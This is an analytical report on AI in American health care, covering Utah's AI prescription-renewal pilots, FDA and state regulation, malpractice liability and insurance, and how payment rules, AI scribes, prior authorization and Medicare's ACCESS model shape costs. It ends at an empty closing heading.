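The pilot was still in its first stage in August, seven months after it opened, so the service, though described as autonomous, had not yet renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28 percent of requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those.

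Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would have renewed about two that neither doctor supported, and it held back about nine it could have approved. At best it could have handled about 80 of the 100 alone. That would save doctors a lot of time, but the evidence has serious limits. The sample was small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case from the information the AI had collected. One objection in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

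About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because most benefits will be measured in later stages. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit.

A few hundred renewals cannot show that a service is safe. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if no serious harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. After 250 harmless renewals, the rate could be as high as 1 in 83, and after 1,250, about 1 in 400. To show that serious harm is rarer than 1 in 100,000, Doctronic would need about 300,000 harmless renewals. If regulators want this much evidence before they relax human review, they have to let the service grow large while doctors still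 check it.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. The state replied that doctors were approving every renewal, and the two sides formed a working group. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the later stages, in which human review becomes occasional. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing medical record.

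Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The office can choose to extend it by one year, up to twice. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he wants the AI to order tests and analyze the results, in addition to renewing prescriptions.

### Other pilots and other states

Utah has set stricter targets for psychiatric drugs. Legion Health's AI, which renews prescriptions for some of them, must match doctors' decisions in more than 98 percent of its first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of both targets, and the 97 percent it reached after second reviews would also miss them.

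In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed AI to issue first prescriptions, for mild and moderate acne. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face and chooses among approved creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. Doctors must approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. They then review those for the next 500 patients daily, after the AI has issued them, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations.

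Two more Utah pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy, had been approved but had not started as of October. State officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 other proposals, according to slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

Other states have programs that could allow similar experiments. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware, and Fierce Healthcare adds Wyoming. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. But these programs let regulators suspend rules only for a particular company, so patients see no change until a company and a regulator agree on terms.

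### Federal approval

Utah's officials can suspend the state's own rules but not federal law, which requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to prescribe the drug. Utah's pilots therefore issue every prescription under the name and license of a doctor, who may never see the patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is still unclear whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether a tool may prescribe at all. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilots continue, but building a national business on the FDA's restraint is risky because a new commissioner could take a different view.

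The FDA's general policy favors AI that assists professionals. Under a 2016 law, software that advises a health professional is not a medical device if the professional can review the basis for its advice and does not rely mainly on that advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly. The FDA used to treat software that gives a doctor a single recommendation as a device. Under guidance relaxed in January 2026, it generally does not regulate such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the law's other conditions. A company can therefore often avoid FDA review by keeping a doctor in charge, but the service still has to cover the cost of the doctor.

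Autonomous AI products have won approval when they perform a narrow task. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for damage without a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, it detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91 percent of the others. A chatbot that will discuss any complaint is much harder to test, because there is no single correct answer to compare its replies with. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health products that use generative AI, the agency had not authorized any.

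AI software also changes often, and getting a new approval for every update would be slow. Since December 2024, FDA guidance has let companies describe planned changes in advance and make them later without a new application.

Approval can be expensive, but its cost is spread over all the cases a product handles. If a trial and an application cost $20 million, that adds $2 to each of 10 million cases, or $200 to each of 100,000 cases. A compulsory three-minute check adds $10 to every case, however many there are. So care for common conditions can be very cheap even with a demanding test before approval, though the test may keep companies from developing products for rare conditions.

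Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, has proposed making AI eligible to prescribe drugs. Under his bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a tool would need both a state's permission and FDA authorization. The bill had no cosponsors and had not moved since its referral to a House committee in January 2025, according to an April 2026 update of Legisletter's *H.R. 238*. Senator Ted Cruz's broader SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers of federal rules for up to ten years.

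### Bans and compulsory visits

Some states, by contrast, are restricting AI in mental health care. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use it for scheduling and notes. Nevada passed similar restrictions two months earlier. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal information.

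State legislators introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care in the first eight months of 2025 and enacted a small fraction of them, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that states continued to restrict autonomous clinical decisions by AI in 2026, and cites new laws in Maine and Arizona.

Supporters of the therapy bans point to young people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. But the bans also exclude products that might help. In a Dartmouth College trial published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a specially trained chatbot called Therabot or waited for it. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, far more than in the group that waited. The trial did not compare Therabot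 with a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, so the results don't show that unsupervised AI therapy is safe, but they give regulators a reason to test it. Meanwhile, Illinois residents can still discuss their problems with general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed or tested as treatments.

Other laws require patients to meet a clinician. A 2008 federal law, the Ryan Haight Act, generally requires at least one in-person examination before a practitioner can prescribe a controlled drug over the internet. Congress named it after a California teenager who died after buying painkillers online from a doctor he had never met. Controlled drugs also include stimulants for attention deficit disorder and many drugs for anxiety. The government suspended the examination rule during the Covid-19 pandemic and, at the start of 2026, extended the suspension until December 31, 2026.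 The suspension lets doctors prescribe these drugs by video, but AI still can't prescribe them because only a practitioner registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration can.

Medicare has a similar rule, which requires an in-person visit before a patient can get mental health care at home by video. Congress has postponed it repeatedly, most recently until 2028. Many states also bar doctors from prescribing solely on the basis of an online questionnaire. Even in Utah's pilot, AI can renew a patient's prescriptions only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician, though the visit can be by video.

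Such visits can account for most of the cost of an otherwise automated service. A Utah patient who renewed a drug every 90 days would pay Doctronic about $16 a year. If the patient also needed one $39 visit a year, the total would be $55, about 70 percent of it for the visit. The visit might be worth the money if the clinician found a problem that the AI could not detect.

### What happened when nurses gained independence

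For decades, states have experimented with looser licensing by letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work. Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose common illnesses and prescribe drugs. More than half the states let them do so without a doctor's supervision, and the rest require some form of agreement with a doctor.

In a 2016 study, Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared states before and after changes to the rules on how independently nurse practitioners can work. They found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3 to 16 percent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned somewhat less. The researchers found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums, though both are crude measures of the quality of a checkup.

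Studies comparing the quality of nurses' and doctors' care give mixed results. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomized trials, mostly in primary care, concluded that trained nurses probably achieve results as good as doctors' or better. But the nurses' consultations were longer, and the effect on costs was uncertain. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied harder cases in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Whether a patient saw a doctor or a nurse practitioner depended partly on who was working that day, which made the comparison fairer. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11 percent longer and raised the cost of their care by 7 percent, and more of their patients later had a preventable hospital stay. But individuals varied widely, and in more than a third of randomly chosen pairs, the nurse practitioner did better than the doctor.

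Allowing nurse practitioners to practice independently cut the price of a checkup by at most 16 percent, even though they earn less than half as much as doctors. Many patients continued to see doctors, a nurse practitioner's time is still expensive, and insurers set many of the prices. AI that practices independently could cut the cost per case by much more, because each extra case costs almost nothing. But insurers would still set many of the prices, so patients and taxpayers might not get the full saving.

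The nurse studies also suggest that regulators should decide task by task how much independence to allow, since nurses did well in routine primary care and worse in emergencies. Utah's pilots follow this approach by starting with stable patients and common drugs.

### Who pays for a mistake

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor failed to meet the *standard of care* and that this failure caused harm. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. If a product caused the harm, the patient can hold its manufacturer liable under *product liability* law by showing that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

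With assistive AI, a harmed patient is most likely to sue the doctor, because the doctor made the decision. The patient could also sue the hospital for choosing or maintaining the software badly. Suing the software company is harder, partly because American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The maker of a medical product can also usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. In the European Union, a revised directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026 explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

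Few real cases exist, so researchers have used mock juries to study how AI might affect verdicts. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient toward a doctor who had accepted AI advice to give standard treatment than toward one who had rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, participants were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who had rejected the advice.

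In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and 73 percent when the radiologist had overruled an AI that found the bleeding. A doctor who expects juries to think this way has a reason to follow up every warning, including the false ones. Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

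When AI acts autonomously, a court has no doctor's decision to judge. A patient could sue the company that made the software, the clinic that chose it, or both. Courts have not settled whether to compare the software with a competent doctor or with other software. The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts responsibility for its product's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued that developers of autonomous AI should bear the liability, which would protect its members.

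Utah's agreements leave patients' right to sue intact. Companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought such a policy. Each prescription renewal names a doctor as the prescriber, but under the agreement the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being named. State officials have told the medical board about updates to the pilot's terms that are meant to clarify liability.

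### How insurers price the risk

Malpractice insurers base premiums on how often doctors in the same specialty and area have faced claims and how much those claims cost. An obstetrician in Miami can pay more than $200,000 a year, about four times as much as one in Los Angeles. Insurers have almost no such history for autonomous AI. Suppose a successful claim over a bad renewal costs $500,000 on average. If one renewal in a million leads to a successful claim, the insurer needs 50 cents per renewal to cover the cost. If one in 100,000 does, the insurer needs $5, which is more than Doctronic's fee. The pilot has covered only a few hundred cases, too few to tell these rates apart, so a cautious insurer will charge for the higher rate or refuse to sell a policy.

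The risk of software errors is also harder for insurers to pool, because a faulty update could harm thousands of people in different states on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms only that doctor's own patients. Some insurers are limiting their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business coverage. These clauses do not apply to malpractice policies, but they reflect insurers' uncertainty about the risk.

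Malpractice liability costs little compared with total health spending. Mello and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the American medical liability system cost $55.6 billion a year, or 2.4 percent of health spending. About $46 billion of that was *defensive medicine*, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits. Payments to patients, legal fees and other direct costs were about 0.4 percent of spending. At the same shares of spending, the 2024 total would be about $127 billion, including about $23 billion in direct costs.

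Defensive medicine is hard to measure, and the true figure may be higher. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. These patients' hospital care cost about 5 percent less than if they had been able to sue, with no clear harm to their health. Even so, abolishing malpractice law would not make medicine cheap. Liability will affect the future cost of care more if it leads hospitals to keep doctors checking cases that AI could safely handle alone.

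### Whom the rules protect

Andreessen's description of doctors as a cartel has some support. Practicing professionals hold most of the seats on many licensing boards, so they help decide who may compete with them. In North Carolina, dentists complained about the low prices non-dentists charged for teeth whitening, and the state's dental board, run mainly by dentists, ordered the non-dentists to stop. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. Child checkups also cost more in states that restrict nurse practitioners, which suggests that licensing rules can protect incomes without clearly protecting patients.

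The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known argument for such rules in 1963. Patients usually cannot judge medical advice, even afterward, because the outcome would often have been the same whatever the doctor did. If buyers can't tell good care from bad, a careless seller can undercut a careful one. In 1937, an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Patients would have similar trouble judging a chatbot's advice, because it can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

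AI weakens part of Arrow's argument because regulators can test software more thoroughly than they can test a doctor. They can give it thousands of past cases, repeat the test after every update and publish the results. Patients could then judge the software's quality better than they can judge a doctor's from a diploma. But the test has to resemble real care, and someone must keep watching for harm after approval. Utah's officials have suggested several ways to do this, including continuing supervision by a doctor, formal clinical trials, and a license that software would earn through FDA evaluation followed by a state-monitored "digital residency".

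Strict rules can also harm patients by leaving them without care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient in one of these areas who runs out of blood pressure pills may go weeks without treatment if an AI can't renew the prescription. For that patient, AI renewal could be an improvement even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a city full of clinics. But Utah's pilot has so far measured only how often doctors agree with the AI, not whether patients stay healthier than they would have without it.

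## How payment rules and market power set the price

A clinic sees 20 patients a day and spends $2,400 a day on its doctor, nurse, rent and supplies, so each visit costs $120 to produce. Insurers pay a fixed fee of $150 a visit. The clinic then adopts AI that takes histories and writes notes, which lets the same staff see 30 patients a day. Suppose for now that the software is free and that enough patients want the extra visits.

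| Per day | Before AI | AI, same fee | AI, fee of $110 | AI, fee of $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unit cost | $120 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Payers' spending | $3,000 | $4,500 | $3,300 | $3,000 |
| Clinic's surplus | $600 | $2,100 | $900 | $600 |

If the fee stays at $150 while the cost of a visit falls by a third, payers get none of the saving, and they spend 50 percent more because there are 50 percent more visits. Cutting the fee to $110 would give payers the whole $40 saving on each visit, but the extra visits would still raise their spending by $300 a day. Their total spending would stay the same only if the fee fell to $100.

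If patients paid the whole bill themselves, a clinic could attract them from a rival that charges $150 by charging $140, and then another would try $130. But a patient with a $20 copayment has no reason to switch to a clinic that charges the insurer less, so the fee stays at $150 until somebody decides to change it.

Medicare bases its fees for doctors largely on estimates of the time and effort each service takes, plus office costs. AI that saves time should eventually lower fees, but the estimates rely heavily on surveys of doctors and can go years without being revised. For 2026, Medicare made a 2.5 percent cut to the part of most procedure fees that pays for the doctor's work, on the assumption that doctors had become more efficient. It exempted office visits from the cut.

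In *Opportunities for Technology-Enabled Care*, a paper from the US health department, Anderson, Couture and colleagues (2025) argue that fee-for-service payment is riskier when software provides the service than when people do. A doctor can see only so many patients in a day, which limits how much an insurer has to pay, while software can repeat a service almost without limit. They cite estimates that AI lets each user handle 20 to 29 percent more visits, worth $58,000 to $84,000 a year in extra revenue.

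Their example is software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. After Medicare began paying extra for it in the early 2000s, most American clinics adopted it, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms read with and without the software and found that it had not made radiologists more accurate. The modern software in the Swedish trial is much better, but a separate fee for each use would still pay as much for a bad program as for a good one.

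### How bargaining divides the saving

Private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals and clinics, so they could demand a share of what AI saves. Their share depends on how much each side needs the other. Suppose an insurer would pay up to $200 a visit before dropping a clinic from its network, and the clinic would refuse anything below its unit cost. The price will fall between that unit cost and $200. In the table, the clinic's bargaining power is the share of that gap it captures.

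| Clinic's bargaining power | Price when a visit costs $120 | Price when a visit costs $80 | Pass-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (many rivals nearby) | $136 | $104 | 80% |
| 50% | $160 | $140 | 50% |
| 80% (few rivals nearby) | $184 | $176 | 20% |

A clinic owned by the only hospital system in town would therefore keep most of the saving. Zack Cooper and colleagues found in private insurers' claims that American hospitals with no local rivals charge about 12 percent more than those with at least four. When hospitals within five miles of each other merged, their prices rose by about 6 percent.

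Those figures show how high prices are, but mergers provide some evidence of how much of a cost reduction hospitals pass on. Matt Schmitt found in 2017 that hospitals' costs fell by 4 to 7 percent after another hospital company bought them. Those who pay for care do not seem to have received that saving, since most research finds that mergers between nearby hospitals raise prices. But mergers also increase bargaining power, so a hospital that cuts its costs with AI without gaining such power might pass on more of the saving.

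Lower hospital prices reduce premiums only if insurers pass on the savings. Federal law requires health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care and quality improvement, depending on the market, and to refund any shortfall. The rule limits how much of a saving they can keep, but it also ties their permitted margin to total spending, which gives them less reason to reduce spending. Leemore Dafny and colleagues estimated that mergers among insurers had raised premiums by about 7 percent by 2007. Most large employers avoid part of this problem because they pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan.

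The shares of a saving passed on at each stage multiply. If a clinic passes on half of its saving to an insurer and the insurer passes on four-fifths of what it receives, 40 percent of the original saving reaches the people who pay premiums.

The company that sells the AI will also want a share. At the fixed fee of $150, the software adds $1,500 a day to the clinic's surplus, so a vendor with no competitors could charge nearly that much, even if the computing cost only a few dollars. Competition would push the price down toward vendors' costs. According to Anderson and colleagues, the more Medicare pays for an AI-assisted service, the more vendors charge providers for it, and Medicare may respond to those charges by paying even more. So the tenfold yearly fall in the price of AI could lower a vendor's costs for years without lowering a hospital's software bill.

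### AI scribes and bigger bills

A clinic can also raise its average price without negotiating, by billing more visits at higher levels of complexity. Medicare paid roughly $90 for a level 3 office visit with an established patient in 2025, $130 for level 4 and $180 for level 5. The doctor justifies the level by documenting the seriousness of the problems, the information reviewed and the risk of the treatment. AI scribes, which write up visits from recordings, include details that a tired doctor would leave out, so more visits qualify for a higher level and *billing intensity* rises.

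PHTI's *Administrative AI* (April 2026) reports on a workshop with executives from hospitals, insurers and technology companies. According to the report, AI scribes save each physician about two hours per year, or around half a minute per working day, which is far too little to fit in 20 percent more visits. Insurers at the workshop said that billing intensity jumped as soon as providers started using the tools. If both are right, scribes have so far affected spending mainly through the price of visits rather than their number.

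PHTI reports that after a hospital system introduced an AI scribe, it billed 7 percent more level 4 visits and 5 percent more level 5 visits with established patients, and its revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month. The figure comes from a return-on-investment study of products made by Suki, which sells AI scribes. Vendors have an incentive to publicize their most profitable customers, and other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the increase. The amount is still plausible. At Medicare's rates, billing 25 visits a month at level 4 instead of level 3 would bring in about $1,000 more, and 25 visits a month is little more than one per working day.

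Insurers have published the most detailed evidence on hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. Hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each stay, with a larger payment if the patient has complications. In the tenth of hospitals where billing intensity grew fastest, the share of stays billed as complex rose 13 percentage points, from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with about 4 points in the other hospitals.

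The researchers then looked for signs that patients had really become sicker. One diagnosis that can raise the payment for a birth is anemia caused by heavy bleeding, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anemia, hospitals where the diagnosis grew fast | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
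| Anemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Diagnoses of anemia tripled at the first group of hospitals, while transfusions rose by less than half a percentage point. Milder anemia needs only iron, so transfusions would not necessarily rise with diagnoses. Some of the increase may also be cases these hospitals had previously failed to record, since their diagnosis rate started well below that of the others, but it ended well above. At one hospital system where the diagnosis had become especially common, an insurer's auditors found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria.

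Wennberg and colleagues estimate that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that higher billing intensity without more treatment caused about a fifth of the increase. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that aggressive AI-enabled coding cost about $2.3 billion nationally, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The $2.3 billion covers three years, according to *Payer study* (2026) from HFMA, an association of health care finance managers. It is about 0.05 percent of US hospital spending over a three-year period.

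The evidence that AI caused the increase is weak. The researchers did not know which hospitals used AI, so they relied on billing intensity rising as the tools spread. But it was also rising between 2012 and 2019, before these tools existed. The insurers that supplied the data are in a dispute with hospitals about these bills. Hospitals say they are recording diagnoses more precisely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the American Hospital Association in turn accuses insurers of upcoding, or billing for more complexity than is justified. It cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that Medicare pays more for sicker members.

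Payers' spending rises whether the new codes are accurate or inflated. Insurers agreed to today's fees when doctors' notes were less complete, so fuller notes raise the average payment even if nobody exaggerates. The same thing happened after Medicare introduced a finer classification of hospital stays in 2007. Hospitals' coding improved, payments rose faster than patients' needs, and Congress eventually ordered Medicare to recover $11 billion by paying lower rates. Some participants in PHTI's workshop proposed that payers similarly lower the prices of level 4 and level 5 visits at practices whose billing intensity suddenly rises.

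Insurers have begun to respond on their own. PHTI describes algorithms that automatically lower the billing level of a claim, known as downcoding, and others that compare a doctor's bills with those of doctors with similar patients. Doctors have protested, and several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict automated downcoding. Across-the-board cuts also hurt practices that never bought an AI scribe, many of them small or rural. If AI lets large hospitals bill 5 percent more and insurers cut everyone's payments by 3 percent, a rural clinic without AI loses 3 percent and has a strong reason to buy the software too.

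### Prior authorization

American insurers require *prior authorization*, or approval in advance, for many scans, operations and drugs. PHTI estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Only 40 percent of these transactions are automated, and the rest go by phone, fax or manual data entry. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 percent of those codes.

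Providers use AI to fill in forms, argue that a treatment is necessary and draft appeals, while insurers use it to sort and evaluate the requests. Both sides may spend less on each message, but they may also send many more. If a round of messages costs $70 in total and AI halves that to $35, the saving disappears once the average request takes twice as many rounds. Workshop participants told PHTI that they were already seeing such "bot wars", and one provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

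The tedium of prior authorization also saves insurers money, because it discourages some requests. Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied prior authorization in Medicare's drug plans, where the government assigns some low-income people to a plan at random. Requiring authorization for a drug cut its use by about 27 percent. The rules reduced drug spending by $96 per person per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs. If AI makes requesting authorization effortless, more patients will get the drug their doctor preferred, including some who need it, and insurers will have to refuse more requests openly or pay for them.

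AI could do more good by preventing disputes. In one example from PHTI, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy when the standard is 12. Software could point this out during the appointment, approve 12 sessions immediately and list the evidence needed for the other six. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, says its pilot with the Cleveland Clinic reduced appeals by 88 percent and denials for missing information by 68 percent. From January 2027, a federal rule will require many insurers to let providers check requirements and receive decisions electronically. That should speed up simple requests, but the most expensive disputes are about what is "medically necessary", which insurers will still define differently.

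### Three ways to pay for autonomous care

Payers use prior authorization to try to control spending one treatment at a time. They could instead change what they pay for. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (July 2026) compares the payment options for treating high blood pressure. Effective drugs are cheap and the result is easy to measure, yet fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control.

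Doctors usually adjust blood pressure drugs at visits that may be months apart. Assistive AI can track readings from a home cuff and recommend a new dose, but a clinician must approve each change. One clinician told PHTI that this "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who could spend the time on visits they can bill for. Autonomous AI would adjust the dose with little or no clinician involvement.

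Suppose a practice sees each patient four times a year. Each visit costs the practice $120 and brings in a $150 fee. Autonomous AI could do the monitoring for $50 per patient a year and leave only one visit, so the practice's annual cost per patient would fall from $480 to $170. The table shows what the payer would spend and what the practice would keep under different payment rules.

| Payment for one patient for a year | Payer spends | Practice keeps |
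| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee-for-service, four visits, no AI | $600 | $120 |
| Fee-for-service, AI earns nothing | $150 | −$20 |
| Fee-for-service, $30 for each weekly AI review | $1,710 | $1,540 |
| Capitation of $600 | $600 | $430 |
| Outcome-based, $360 if blood pressure is controlled | $360 | $190 |
| Outcome-based, $180 if it is not | $180 | $10 |

Under ordinary fee-for-service, the practice would lose money by using the cheaper method. Paying for each AI review would fix that, but reviews cost the practice almost nothing, so it would want to bill for as many as the payer allowed. Payments for remote monitoring have already had some of this effect. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which practices that adopted remote monitoring increased their Medicare revenue by 20 percent compared with similar practices. PHTI estimates that remote monitoring for diabetes adds around $2,000 per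 user to private insurers' yearly spending, according to Axios.

Capitation, a fixed payment per patient, rewards a medical practice for cutting its costs, but the payer saves nothing until it negotiates a lower payment. Capitation has not led to rapid adoption of digital technology so far. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organizations with contracts that reward them for keeping total costs down. Only a third had adopted digital technology for treating opioid addiction, and they used it to supplement ordinary care, not replace it.

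One reason is that most practices deal with many insurers that pay in different ways. If 20 of the practice's 100 patients were under capitation and the other 80 under ordinary fee-for-service, switching everyone to AI would gain it $6,200 on the first group and lose it $11,200 on the second, a net loss of $5,000 before the cost of retraining staff and buying software. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran a remote program in which software guided treatment and pharmacists supervised staff without clinical licenses. The results were promising, but the program was hard to expand because it required investment and had no lasting source of payment.

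The contest over billing codes also continues under capitation, because many capitation contracts pay more for patients with more diagnoses. Anderson and colleagues report that organizations with these contracts are using AI heavily to find those diagnoses.

Outcome-based payment is the only option in the table that both lowers the payer's spending and leaves the practice better off for using AI successfully. It works best when a single provider can change a single measurable result, such as blood pressure. It is harder to apply to someone with diabetes, depression and a bad back, who sees several clinicians, because no one can easily tell whose work improved the patient's health. PHTI therefore expects different kinds of care to need different payment methods. It recommends starting with prices high enough to attract providers and lowering them as evidence accumulates and costs fall.

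### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare began the largest test of this idea on July 5, 2026. The ACCESS model, short for Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions, is scheduled to run for ten years. It pays organizations to manage chronic conditions, whatever mixture of staff and software they use. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives these maximum yearly payments per patient:

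| Conditions | First year | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High blood pressure, high cholesterol, obesity, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease, artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The amounts include the patient's 20 percent share, which organizations may waive. For a diabetes patient in the first year, Medicare's own share is $336. Medicare pays half of this in monthly installments and withholds the other half until the year is over. A patient with high blood pressure meets the blood pressure target if the upper reading is below 130 at the end of the year or has fallen by at least 15 points, for example from 160 to 145. If at least half of an organization's patients meet every target that applies to them, such as those for blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, it can receive full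 payment for all its patients.

A success can therefore cost more than the table suggests. If exactly half the diabetes patients meet their targets, Medicare and the patients pay up to $840 for each one who does. Part of that money will pay for improvement that would have happened anyway. Blood pressure fluctuates, so people who enroll when theirs is unusually high will tend to have a lower reading later even without treatment. Only a comparison with similar patients outside the model can show how much the care itself achieved.

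The rates are still low. Medicare's older codes for remote monitoring can pay a practice roughly $90 a month per patient, whereas ACCESS pays at most $35. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, the yearly maximum of $420 buys about two hours of a doctor's time and leaves nothing for software or other staff. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios that Medicare clearly wants companies to rely on technology rather than people. To avoid paying twice, Medicare can also reduce an organization's payment if too many of its patients get similar services from other providers, though it still pays separately for drugs, laboratory tests and scans.

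Some well-known digital health companies have refused to join at these rates. Wei-Li Shao, president of Omada Health, said in Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* that the payments do not cover the cost of good care. Hinge Health and Sword Health, which treat joint and muscle pain remotely, also stayed out of the first group. Those that joined include Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, and the device makers Withings and Whoop. Ashul Govil, a medical director at one of the participating companies, warned that most of the new entrants had never delivered care or shown results for patients. ACCESS therefore also tests whether inexperienced companies can safely treat older people with chronic diseases.

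By September, CMS had accepted 160 organizations into ACCESS (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). Private insurers and managers of public plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payment methods. In November, Medicare was sending patients letters about the program (NCPA, 2026, *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*). In 2027, CMS will add the lung disease COPD, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). The first patients will finish their year of care in July 2027, so it is too early to say whether ACCESS improves health or saves money.

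ACCESS may also add to spending at first. A patient's regular doctor can collect about $30 for each review of an ACCESS company's work, up to roughly $100 a year. NCPA, which represents independent pharmacies, tells its members that three contacts with a patient in a year could earn them $100. If these patients keep visiting their doctors as often as before, Medicare will pay for ACCESS in addition to those visits. Hospitals and ordinary practices have less reason to join because an organization in ACCESS can't bill Medicare in other ways for the patients it enrolls. AI may therefore spread fastest outside the places where most patients get care.

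### Prices that fall on a schedule

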